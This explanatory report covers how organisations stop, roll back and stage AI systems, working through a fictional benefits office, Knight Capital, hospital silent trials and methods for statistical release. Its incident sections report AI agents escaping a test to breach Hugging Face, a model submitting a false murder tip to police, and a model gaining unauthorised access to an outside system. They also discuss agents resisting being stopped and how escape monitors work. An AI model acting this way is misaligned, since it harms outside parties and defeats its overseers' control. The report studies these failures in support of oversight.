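# Stopping, rolling back and staging the release of AI systems under human oversight

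## What it means to stop, roll back and stage an AI system

Organisations that run AI systems need some way to take back control when a system goes wrong. They can give a new version to a few users before everyone gets it. They can also halt a system that is already running, replace it with an older version, or repair the damage it did before anyone noticed the problem. Public debate tends to call all of this a "kill switch", a term that leaves out most of the difficulty.

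The kill switch comes from heavy industry. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches* (an explainer published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in November 2026), describe kill switches as a way for organisations to quickly shut down whatever they believe is contributing to a harmful event. Refineries and chemical plants use them routinely. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Scientific American, September 2026), Mark Nitzberg, the executive director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, says that a factory has one big switch for all its machines, but that for AI the idea is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

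A *stop* is any act that halts a system or part of it. A system is *interruptible* if authorised people can pause, redirect or stop it while it runs and the system does not prevent them. The *overseer* is the person whose job is to watch the system and step in.

### A benefits office with a bad update

Most of the difficulties arise in ordinary settings. In a fictional example, with round figures to keep the arithmetic simple, an AI system at a public benefits office decides 600 claims a day and wrongly refuses 2% of them, or 12 people a day. Then the supplier installs a faulty update and the rate rises to 5%, or 30 people a day. Letters go out the next morning. Once a week, the office sends the bank a payment file that leaves out the people the system refused. Once a month, it passes debts to a collection agency, including debts that exist only because a wrong refusal turned earlier payments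 into overpayments. Appeals arrive after about 30 days.

The printer, the bank and the collection agency are *intermediaries*, which pass on or transform the system's output before it has its final effect. People who receive that output may then rely on it to make a *downstream decision*. For example, a landlord may turn down a tenant after reading a refusal letter, and may not know that any AI was involved.

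### Four acts that do different work

*Staged release* limits how many people a fault affects. The office gradually gives the new version more claims or more power to act, and decides after each step whether to continue. It might begin with a *shadow run*, in which the update works on real claims but its decisions affect nobody. The next step could be a *canary release*, in which the update decides a small share of real claims and staff compare its results with the old version's. If the faulty update gets 60 of the 600 claims, it wrongly refuses 3 people a day instead of 30. This reduces the harm before anyone has understood the fault. But three people a day are still wrongly refused, and if nobody compares the results, the office will widen the release on schedule.

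A stop prevents new decisions but doesn't affect letters already in the post. 600 people a day still need an answer, and the people, procedures or simpler software that do the work in the meantime are the *fallback*. An office without one would replace 30 wrong refusals a day with 600 undecided claims, and the delay may hurt a claimant waiting for rent money as much as a wrong refusal would.

An AI system must also halt in a *safe state*, a condition that designers choose so that the halt itself does no harm. For the office, this might mean that unfinished claims stay open, existing payments continue and no half-written file reaches the bank. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, retells what happened at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, when people overlooked this. In July 2013 an engineer parked a crude-oil train for the night on a slope above the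 town, with too few hand brakes on to hold it alone. A fire broke out in the lead locomotive. Firefighters shut off its fuel and, as railway instructions directed, switched off the electrical breakers, which left no engine running to feed the air brakes. The pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where the derailment, fire and explosions killed 47 people.

*Rollback* returns a system, or the data it changed, to an earlier known state. Restoring the old version of the system cuts the office's wrong refusals from 30 a day to 12, which is still too many. Rolling back the data is riskier. If the office restores last week's database, it loses a week of new claims and correct decisions along with the wrong ones, and its records no longer match the letters it has sent.

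Effects that have already reached people outside the office can't be erased, so they need a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets them. Once the office has found the affected claimants, it can send a back payment or a corrected letter, or tell the agency to drop a debt. If the faulty version is still running, another 30 people need corrections each day.

Organisations often perform one of these acts without the others. Perez mentions the 2023 recall of two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature, which consisted of a software update sent over the air while every car stayed on the road. By contrast, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of the second crash and before any finding of cause, though it let planes already in the air fly on to their "soonest planned landing". It lifted the order only in November 2020, once it had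 specified the corrective work that each aircraft needed.

Those flights show that harm can continue after somebody gives the order to stop. *Time to stop* therefore runs from the first harmful output to the last harmful effect. It includes the time needed to detect the problem, decide what to do, act, and let work in progress finish. That last stage took hours for the grounded fleet, and for the benefits office it lasts as long as the collection agency keeps writing to people.

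### The escalator, the plant, the railway and the agent

Perez sorts stops into four types, three of them named after machines that people learned to halt long before AI. For each type, Perez asks what people can physically halt, who may halt it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts.

The red emergency button beside an escalator is the simplest case of a stop control. The danger is visible, anyone present may press the button, and pressing it is generally safe. Yet people may still fail to use it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and the moving steps pulled his shirt tight against his neck. Perez recounts that people walked by for over twenty minutes, as the station's cameras recorded, and nobody pressed the marked button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The transit authority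 then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person that July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents cannot show that the campaign made the difference, but they do show that the problem was people's failure to press the button, not the button itself. Stopping an escalator needlessly is also a mistake, because a sudden halt can throw riders off their feet. Washington's transit authority once chose not to advertise its escalator buttons because it feared pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

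Halting a chemical plant is not safe by default, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check. An abrupt halt can cause the explosion or toxic release that the operators wanted to avoid, so trained staff shut the plant down in a written sequence. Automatic shutdown systems, relief valves and physical containment provide backup, each covering failures that the other layers miss. Perez finds that AI agents also need an orderly shutdown, since a halted agent leaves behind tasks it had scheduled and instructions it had sent, and somebody has to close each of them in turn.

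Trains share track, so halting one changes what the trains behind it may safely do. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the rear guard of a stalled train to go back along the line, at least three-quarters of a mile unless he reached a signal box sooner, and lay small explosive charges on the rail. When the next driver heard them go off, he knew to stop. Passenger alarms on current trains reflect the same concern. If someone pulls one between stations, the train keeps moving and the driver decides where to halt. This is sensible, but it is hard on frightened passengers. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

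Perez's fourth type is the AI *agent*, a system that takes actions through tools over several steps with limited supervision. Its activity runs across a developer's model, a deployer's software, a cloud company's servers and various outside services, and each owner can halt only part of it. Feldgoise and colleagues reach a similar view from the engineering side. They write that a switch can sit at many levels, cutting off anything from one chip or network address to an entire data centre, and that whoever has technical control at a given level may not be the company that built the AI.

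An incident in July 2026 illustrates divided ownership. About 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test onto the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI did not trace the intrusion to its own agents until four days later. Unlike a train or a reactor, an agent may also act against an attempt to stop it.

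The four types come from a lawyer's sorting of past cases rather than from measurement, and Perez allows that real systems mix them. The benefits office's system is one such mix. Its software decides claims and is hardly an agent in the full sense, but stopping it requires a plant operator's care with the payment file and railway-style messages to the printer, the bank and the agency. If the supplier hosts the model and the office only has an account, ownership is also divided. The office lacks the escalator's main advantage, which is that any passer-by can see the danger.

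### What a stop takes for granted

A stop in human hands works only if several things hold at once:

1. The harm is visible.
2. Someone is watching.
3. That person understands what they see.
4. That person may act on it.
5. The stop takes hold everywhere the system is at work.
6. People can still reverse the effects.

Human oversight can fail even when the stop button works. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that overseers are effective only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A broken stop button removes the causal power. Even conscientious overseers lose self-control when the job is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander.

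The benefits office is weakest on visibility, because a wrong refusal looks exactly like a right one. The only sign of the bad update is 18 extra refusals among 600 decisions. Perez describes a comparable case, in which an assistant drifts away from its task through a series of reasonable steps, none of which seems to warrant a halt.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data-protection authority for the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a system that detects high uncertainty may still carry on if nobody built in a way to hand the case to a person. It counts relying on the system to call for help with unusual cases among the common mistakes. One of its examples is a welfare system that should alert a person when income records conflict with the income a claimant declared. In a later checklist, EDPS (2026) asks for more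 formal and fail-safe oversight where automated processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, which surely includes a system that can cut off someone's income.

Operators can receive an alarm and still misunderstand its cause. Perez recounts that at DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas in 2014, the control room received several alarms, but staff attributed the high pressure to a familiar condensate problem. The pressure came from methyl mercaptan, and the release killed four workers.

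People who do understand a system may lack the power to intervene. When the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how it applied the algorithm. People with formal authority may not use it. EDPS notes that operators may let a decision stand because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. Pilots have authority and clear instructions, yet only about 3% of unstable landing approaches end in the go-around that the rules require, according to a Flight Safety Foundation figure that Perez cites. Nitzberg, in Hall, worries that people would have to decide on a halt before they have all the information. The EU's AI Act requires a stop function in high-risk systems, but Perez objects that it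 leaves open who may order a stop.

A stop may not reach everything it needs to. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reports two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection but kept running on backup power. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, but a worldwide one would be close to impossible. On a smaller scale, the benefits office can switch off its own system in a minute, but the collection agency's software will keep working through last month's list.

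Whether anyone can still reverse a wrong refusal depends mostly on how much time has passed since the decision. That evening, a clerk can delete it without anyone outside the office ever knowing. By the next morning, a letter is in the post. After the weekly payment run, the claimant is short of money, and paying them late will not undo a missed rent payment. After the monthly transfer, a second organisation has recorded a debt in the claimant's name. The first appeals reach the office only around then, about 30 days after the decision.

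## Working out how much time there is to stop

The harm a fault does before a stop takes effect depends on how fast the system does harm and how long it goes on. If the rate is steady, one multiplication gives an estimate:

*harm = harm rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act + time to run out)*

The bracketed part is the time to stop, and "run out" means work in progress that still has to finish. Detection ends when somebody knows something is wrong, and the decision ends when a person with authority orders a stop.

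### Thirty days against one minute

At the benefits office, the faulty update adds 18 wrongful refusals a day. Suppose nobody notices until appeals come in after 30 days. The manager takes two days to decide, and an engineer needs an hour to switch the update off. By then the software has loaded another day's claims, which it will still process. The delays add 18 × (30 + 2 + 1) = 594 wrongful refusals. The engineer's hour adds only 0.75 of a refusal, so a button that worked in one second would spare less than one claimant.

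| What the office changes | Time to stop, leaving out the hour | Extra wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33 days | 594 |
| Cancels the loaded batch | 32 days | 576 |
| Decides in one day instead of two | 32 days | 576 |
| Detects the fault after 15 days | 18 days | 324 |
| Detects the fault after 7 days | 10 days | 180 |

Each hour saved, at any stage, prevents an average of 0.75 wrong refusals. Detection matters most here because it takes up 30 of the 33 days. Even 30 days is optimistic, because the old version also produced wrong refusals and therefore appeals. On day 30 the office sees only an increase in appeals, which staff may mistake for an ordinary busy week, and another 126 people are wrongly refused each week that they do.

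Instead of waiting for appeals, the office could look for the fault itself by having staff decide 100 randomly chosen claims again by hand each week. They should find about two wrong refusals under the old version and five under the update. If they treat five or more as an alarm, they have a 56% chance of catching the update in any given week and would catch it after about 12 days on average. That would cut the total to roughly 280. The checks would take up clerks' time and also raise a false alarm about one week in twenty, because the old version will sometimes produce five or more wrong refusals by chance.

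The same formula leads to very different advice for a fast agent. Suppose an agent is corrupting 50 records a second. If a person takes one minute to notice an alarm and halt the agent, it will corrupt 3,000 records. If they take an hour, it will corrupt 180,000. A program that cut the agent off within a second would limit the damage to 50 records. Even a one-minute response requires someone to be at the screen and understand the alarm.

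So the benefits office should spend its money on finding faults sooner, and can leave the halt to an engineer who has an hour to do it. The fast agent needs an automatic halt, with people setting the conditions for it beforehand and deciding afterwards whether work may resume. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, describes its own arrangement of this kind in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into categories, checks whether a model is trying to escape its testing environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. If so, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a human.

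Designers can also lower the harm rate. If the agent could change only one record a second, it would damage 60 records during the same one-minute response instead of 3,000. It would also take fifty times as long to do its legitimate work, which may defeat the purpose of using it.

The estimate counts wrongful refusals but leaves out what a bank, a collection agency or a landlord later does in response. It also assumes that the harm rate stays constant, although a badly chosen repair can raise the rate.

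### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

That happened at Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, on 1 August 2012. Its order-routing software was conventional code, not AI, but it acted far faster than the firm's staff could. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. An obsolete function still on that server kept sending orders to the market without taking account of the shares Knight had already bought or sold. From 212 customer orders, the router produced 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The unwanted positions cost Knight more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of trading.

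The first sign came at about 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, when an internal system began sending staff emails that named the router and an error. It had sent 97 of them by 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in one of the firm's accounts and knew almost at once that something was wrong.

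Staff therefore spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing the problem and trying to fix it, while the router stayed connected. The account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which set off the obsolete function on those servers as well and raised the harm rate.

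Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. The SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. A rule such as "disconnect first, diagnose afterwards" would have let them decide faster, even if they took just as long to understand the fault.

An automatic limit would have been faster still. The account had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked it to any control that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits either, so whoever was watching had to remember them. By the end, Knight held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting purchases and sales together. That averages almost $2.5 million a second. Even if the trading began at a tenth of that pace, the account would have passed its limit in under ten seconds.

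### Four days, and 81 days

Perez recounts that Hugging Face noticed and stopped the July 2026 intrusion against it four days before OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents. The public learned of the connection on 21 July, when OpenAI said its models had caused the incident, which Hugging Face had reported the week before, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

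The four days understate OpenAI's delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation run. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Counting from late May, OpenAI had more than a month to intervene before the breach. Somebody had already seen the behaviour, so at least part of the delay was in deciding to act on it.

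Detecting the false police tip took much longer than responding to it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website as though it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and shut down the responsible test process, then told the police on 7 October. The September and October dates come from the police, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

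Detecting the problem therefore took 72 days, while deciding and acting took less than a day. The police learned that their records contained a false tip nine days later, 81 days after the model sent it. The department called the delay "unacceptable". A faster stop button would have made no difference. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) attributes the long wait to the order in which Anthropic reviewed its old test records. The review started in July with cybersecurity tests and ended with the tests that the company considered lower-risk.

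Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action, and rates the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. The police tip had little impact because the department's system marked it as spam and it never reached the centre that vets tips, not because Anthropic acted quickly. If an investigator had taken the tip seriously, they would have had 81 days to act on it.

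Another incident went unnoticed for longer. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic found out in August, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each test, but missed a set in which the model also had internet access. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further incidents of similar severity.

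Anthropic already had the records of both incidents when it went looking for them. Logs make a late investigation possible, but they speed up detection only if a person or program reads them soon after the event. The benefits office would have the same problem if nobody checked its decided claims until the appeals came in.

### What a few steps of warning are worth

The formula counts time from the first harmful output, so an earlier warning can reduce the detection time to zero and leave extra time to respond. Knight had a warning 89 minutes before its first harmful output but did not use that time.

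Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, built a monitor that tries to give such warnings for AI agents. It looks for violations that develop through steps which each seem harmless. For example, an agent may read a confidential file, write a summary and then email it outside the organisation. After each step, the monitor records three things:

- the most sensitive data the agent has read so far
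- the most powerful kind of tool it has used
- how far its actions are reversible

Fixed rules turn these into one of five risk levels, which in rising order are "safe", "mild", "elevated", "critical" and "violated". The researchers used earlier runs to estimate the probability that an agent at each level would move to each of the others in a single step. They treated the process as a Markov chain, which assumes that the next move depends only on the current level. This let them calculate the chance of a violation within any number of steps by repeatedly multiplying the probabilities. Across all tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had a 13% chance of a violation on its next step and a 46% chance within five. The monitor uses separate probabilities for each type of task and intervenes when the chance of a violation passes a set threshold.

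The test used 40 simulated office and technical tasks, with Claude Sonnet as the agent. The researchers estimated the probabilities from 285 runs and tested the monitor on another 72. It flagged 36 of the 38 runs that ended in a violation (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps before the violation, with most warnings coming two to seven steps before. It also flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs, a false-alarm rate of 11.8%, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 27%. A language model that judged each step separately caught 53% of the violations and raised false alarms on 38% of the safe runs.

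Dhodapkar and Pishori measured the lead in steps, so its length in seconds depends on the agent's pace. A lead of 3.7 steps lasts 18.5 seconds if each step takes five seconds, and 3.7 seconds if each takes one. For the agent that changes 50 records a second, the lead would be 0.07 seconds if each change counts as a step. A person who needs a minute to respond would have enough time only if the agent spent more than 16 seconds on each step.

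That is rarely enough time for a person to think, but it is enough for a program to pause the agent. A paused agent takes no further steps, so the overseer can take as long as the task allows. Dhodapkar and Pishori include a pause for human approval among the possible responses. The monitor can look up a probability in under a thousandth of a millisecond, but the fixed rules could classify only about 85% of steps, and a language model had to judge the rest. The language-model judge in the comparison took more than half a second per step, so a fast agent would have to wait for such verdicts.

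The detection score is also less impressive given how violations were spread across task types. All 100 runs on research and communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs. Only 6 of the other 157 runs did, all in system administration or debugging. A crude rule that flagged every run in the first two categories, without examining any steps, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%), nearly matching the monitor's result. The experiment gives little evidence that the monitor can distinguish dangerous runs from safe ones within the same type of task. Some of the recorded violations may also have been harmless, because the monitor detects that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data but cannot check whether the email contained any.

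False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use than in the test. More than half of the test runs ended in a violation, but the rate would presumably be lower in a workplace, because an organisation would switch off agents that committed violations that often. Suppose an organisation gives its agents 10,000 tasks and 1% of them would end in a violation. At the rates from the test, the monitor would catch about 95 of the 100 violations but would also stop about 1,170 harmless tasks, so only about one alarm in thirteen would be real. An overseer who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 105 hours to review them all.

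## Releasing a new version to a few users first

Staged release lowers the rate of harm while people find out whether a new version works, and companies that run AI agents now rely on it. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes starting each new version of an agent on 1–5% of traffic while staff watch its error rate and how often it hands a customer to a human. A rule in *Deploy to a production environment* requires Australian government agencies to phase in AI systems.

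### Four steps, with a rule for each

The benefits office could release its update in four steps: a shadow run on every claim, a canary release on 60 randomly chosen claims a day, a release on half the claims, and a release on all of them. It would write down its rules for when to continue or stop before it starts, because a manager who has promised the update by Friday may find reasons to continue.

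| Step | Live claims the update decides | Go on if | Hold if | Revert if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | None | Staff find at most 7 wrong refusals in 190 audited claims | The update skips claims or answers late | Staff find 8 or more |
| Canary | 10% | Audits pass, and successful appeals are no more common than under the old version | Audits or appeals are incomplete | Staff find 8 or more, or a payment file is corrupt |
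| Half | 50% | The same, and appeals staff keep up | A backlog grows | The same as for the canary |
| Full | 100% | No alarm in 33 days, after which the old version can go | An alarm is unresolved | The same as for the canary |

The number 190 comes from a standard formula. The office knows that the old version wrongly refuses 2% of claims, and it wants to notice a rise to 5%. It accepts a 5% chance of rejecting a sound update and wants an 80% chance of catching the faulty one:

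*n = ((1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95)) ÷ (0.05 − 0.02))² ≈ 190*

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. The formula is approximate and error counts are whole numbers, so a cut-off of eight rejects a sound update about 4% of the time and catches the faulty one about 74% of the time.

The update decides 190 claims before the office knows enough to stop it, which takes about 3 days at the 10% stage and 32 days at a 1% stage. Either way it adds about six wrongful refusals, so the smaller stage doesn't spare anyone. A very small stage protects people only when the evidence comes in late or the fault is much worse than expected.

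Somebody also has to apply the rules. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls for an explicit stop condition, an explicit authority to stop, and a record of which version ran, when, on how much traffic, and why any rollback happened. Under Australia's guidance, *Implement rollout and safe rollback mechanisms*, software reverts the system after a critical failure that the agency has defined in advance, and a person decides what to do about any other failure. At the benefits office, a corrupt payment file could trigger an automatic return to the old version, while a manager would decide how to respond to a rise in wrong refusals.

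### Silent trials in hospitals

Hospitals have published some of the most useful evidence on shadow runs, which they call *silent trials*. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict whether the child will need surgery for a blockage. On a random fifth of the original images, the model scored 0.90. The score is the chance that the model ranks a blocked kidney above an unblocked one, and guessing would score 0.50.

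From August to December 2020, the researchers ran the model on 523 kidneys from new patients. The doctors could not see its predictions and treated the children as usual. The score fell to 0.50. The model classified every kidney as blocked, including all 387 that were not.

The researchers suspected differences between the patients, because the new ones were younger and more often had the blockage on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised its score only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the score to about 0.85. The researchers then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, in which it scored 0.91 to 0.92 but still flagged almost half of the unblocked kidneys. Further tests on the old images could not have exposed the format problem, because the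 model handled those images correctly.

A silent trial also lets researchers wait for outcomes that take time to appear, without putting patients at risk. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London of a model that predicts how long a child with a heart condition will stay. The model made predictions for 1,052 admissions between January and June 2024. Clinicians did not see the predictions, which the researchers compared with how long the children actually stayed.

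Many silent trials are less informative. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 of them, selected from 891 articles. Most reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against the clinical facts on site. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that no formal guidelines exist for such trials. A trial can still find practical faults without checking the predictions. In *STEP*, Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) describe software they built for running silent trials in pathology and list failures such as eligible cases that the system never finds and results that arrive too late to use.

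A shadow run can't show how people respond to the output. At the benefits office, an update in a shadow run doesn't refuse anyone, so it can't prompt appeals or phone calls. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent trial cannot directly establish whether a tool reduces pathologists' workload. Live use may also expose technical problems. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that when Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, gave its clinicians an AI assistant, observers found that slow systems kept the advice from arriving in time, a problem that earlier testing had missed.

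The shadow version also must not have any effect outside the test. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for software engineers, artificial test traffic on a billing system could charge real customers' credit cards. The benefits office would have to keep the shadow version's refusals from reaching the printer or the bank.

### Comparing both versions in the same week

Suppose the office switched every claim to the update on a Monday and compared that week with the one before. Refusals might rise because of the update, or because a local factory had closed and the mix of claimants had changed. Google considers such before-and-after comparisons risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change. The office can avoid this problem by using a *concurrent control group*, which means randomly assigning claims to the old and updated versions during the same week, so that the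 factory closure affects both groups alike.

Meta uses this kind of comparison across thousands of internal services. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the comparison works better than fixed limits for faults that build slowly and for measures that depend on traffic, because daily and weekly swings appear in both groups.

The control group makes the test slower. The figure of 190 applies only if the old version's 2% rate is already known. If the office has to estimate both rates over the same period, it needs about 460 audited claims in each group. That takes nearly 8 days at the 10% stage and requires almost five times as many audits in total.

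A control group also shows only whether the update is worse than the old version. According to acmqueue's *canary analysis* (2018), Google's canary software tests whether the new version is "meaningfully worse", not whether it works well in absolute terms. An update that wrongly refused 12 people a day would pass, because the old version wrongly refuses just as many. The office therefore also needs an absolute limit.

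Either kind of check can miss harm if it compares only averages. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, give an example from Netflix, where they work. Two versions may start films equally fast on average while one makes a few viewers wait far longer. Those viewers often have slow connections already and are the most likely to cancel. The paper proposes tests that compare the whole distribution of waiting times. The office would need something similar for payment delays, since the average delay could be short even if some claimants wait three months.

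### Looking every day without raising false alarms

Staff want to check a canary every day, but ordinary statistical tests don't allow for repeated checks. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if staff run it once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. If they run it at ten evenly spaced points as the data accumulate, and stop at the first alarm, the rate rises to about 19%. Lindon and colleagues found that Netflix developers were repeating tests in this way to catch faults early.

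A *sequential test* keeps the false-alarm rate fixed however often people check the results. In a simple version for the benefits office, staff keep a running score that starts at 1. After each audited claim, they multiply the score by 2.5 if the update wrongly refused the claim (0.05 ÷ 0.02) and by 0.969 if it did not (0.95 ÷ 0.98). Each multiplier is the probability of that result at a 5% error rate divided by its probability at a 2% error rate.

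If the update's true error rate is 2%, the score stays level on average, because 0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × 0.969 = 1. A positive score that starts at 1 and stays level on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The office can therefore check the score after every claim and revert the update if it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole release.

The faulty update would reach 20 after about 200 claims on average. An update that wrongly refused 20% of claims would reach 20 after just over 20 claims, during its first day at the 10% stage. A fixed sample of 190 claims would keep that update running for three days.

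The office also needs a rule for ending the test, because a sound update might never trigger the alarm and the test could run forever. It could release the update to more users once the score falls to 0.2. The faulty update's score would fall that far at most one time in five, while a sound update's would take about two days on average. Lindon and colleagues have a similar rule for their own tests, which lets developers conclude that any remaining difference is too small to matter.

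False alarms matter because engineers stop investigating checks that keep raising them. KL and colleagues describe this happening at Meta, where a failed check pauses or reverses a release. Some checks ran on groups so small that results crossed the limit by chance. The company now lets teams skip a check at stages too small to support a conclusion. Over one year, better checks and default settings cut the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%.

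### A budget for harm

The office can use sequential tests to decide when to stop a stage, but not how large to make the next one. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) gives a way to calculate that size from a harm budget. An organisation decides how much harm it will accept over the whole release, and how much risk of exceeding that amount. Suppose the benefits office plans a release in five weekly stages, sets a budget of 20 extra wrongful refusals, and accepts a 5% risk of exceeding it.

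The method defines harm as the difference between what happened to people under the new version and what would have happened to the same people under the old one. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the method estimates it from the control group.

1. **Divide the risk.** With *T* stages and a total risk *δ*, each stage may carry a risk of 1 − (1 − *δ*)^(1/*T*). For the office this is about 1% a stage. If every stage keeps to its share, the budget survives all five with a probability of at least 0.99⁵, or about 95%.
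2. **Estimate the harm.** The method starts with a rough belief about each version's average result and updates it after every stage. This gives an expected total harm for any number of people in the next stage, and a standard deviation that measures the uncertainty.
3. **Choose the largest safe stage.** The method picks the largest number *m* for which *expected total harm + 2.32 × standard deviation ≤ budget*. The figure 2.32 corresponds to a 1% risk. Finding *m* only requires solving a quadratic equation. The method never gives the new version more than half of the people in a stage, and if no *m* satisfies the condition, nobody gets the new version.

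The uncertainty comes from luck in individual cases and from doubt about the new version's quality. The luck partly cancels out as *m* grows, but the doubt about quality doesn't, because a bad version is bad for everyone who gets it. Early stages have to be small because that doubt is still large.

In a simplified calculation, the office treats the old version's 2% as known and expects the update to match it, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The first stage is then 266 claims, about 6% of a week's 4,200. If staff audit them all and find 5 wrong refusals, the second stage can grow to about 850 claims. If they find 13, the average expected with the faulty update, the second stage shrinks to about 130.

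Li and colleagues tested the method on simulated ten-stage releases with a 5% limit on the risk of exceeding the budget, running each of five scenarios 5,000 times. In four scenarios, the releases exceeded the budget about 1.2% of the time, even when the data did not follow the normal curve that the method assumes. In the fifth, the new version became worse at every stage, and the method failed to control the risk because it predicts each stage from earlier ones. The researchers also simulated a six-stage LinkedIn release from its summary statistics. A version of the method that held back part of the budget for later stages produced a schedule roughly similar to the one LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen by judgement.

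The method assumes that the results of each stage are known before the next begins. If the benefits office relied on appeals to find wrong refusals, it would have none recorded after the first week. The calculation would treat all 266 claims as correctly decided and set the next stage to the maximum, half the week's claims. The faulty update would add 63 wrongful refusals among those 2,100 claims, more than three times the budget for the entire release.

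### When the evidence arrives after the stage has ended

Any release schedule can fail in this way, because a stage can't test for a harm if it ends before evidence of that harm arrives. Suppose the office gives the update 1% of claims in the first week, 10% in the second, 50% in the third and then everything. By the tenth day the update has decided 190 claims, but the appeals against those decisions don't arrive until about day 40. By then the update has been deciding every claim for nearly three weeks and has added about 420 wrongful refusals. Releasing it to everyone on the first day would have added about 540 before the same evidence arrived.

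Also, not everyone who is wrongly refused appeals. If only half do, the office needs about 390 claims instead of 190 to tell the versions apart.

Waiting for the appeals before widening the release takes about 33 days at the 10% stage and 62 days at the 1% stage. If the update keeps running throughout, it adds about 60 wrongful refusals at 10% and 11 at 1%, so the smaller stage does protect people here. The office could do better by giving the update 190 claims, then returning to the old version while it waits for the appeals. That would limit the harm to about six people at either stage.

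Delaying a good update harms people. If an update cut wrongful refusals from 2% to 1%, releasing it to everyone would prevent six wrongful refusals a day. If it were held at 10% of users for 33 days, about 180 more people would be wrongly refused than under an immediate full release.

Immediate audits avoid most of this delay but take staff time. If a clerk needs 20 minutes to decide a claim again, 190 audits take about 63 hours. The clerk may also be unable to recognise a wrong refusal if the file lacks a fact that the claimant would have supplied only on appeal.

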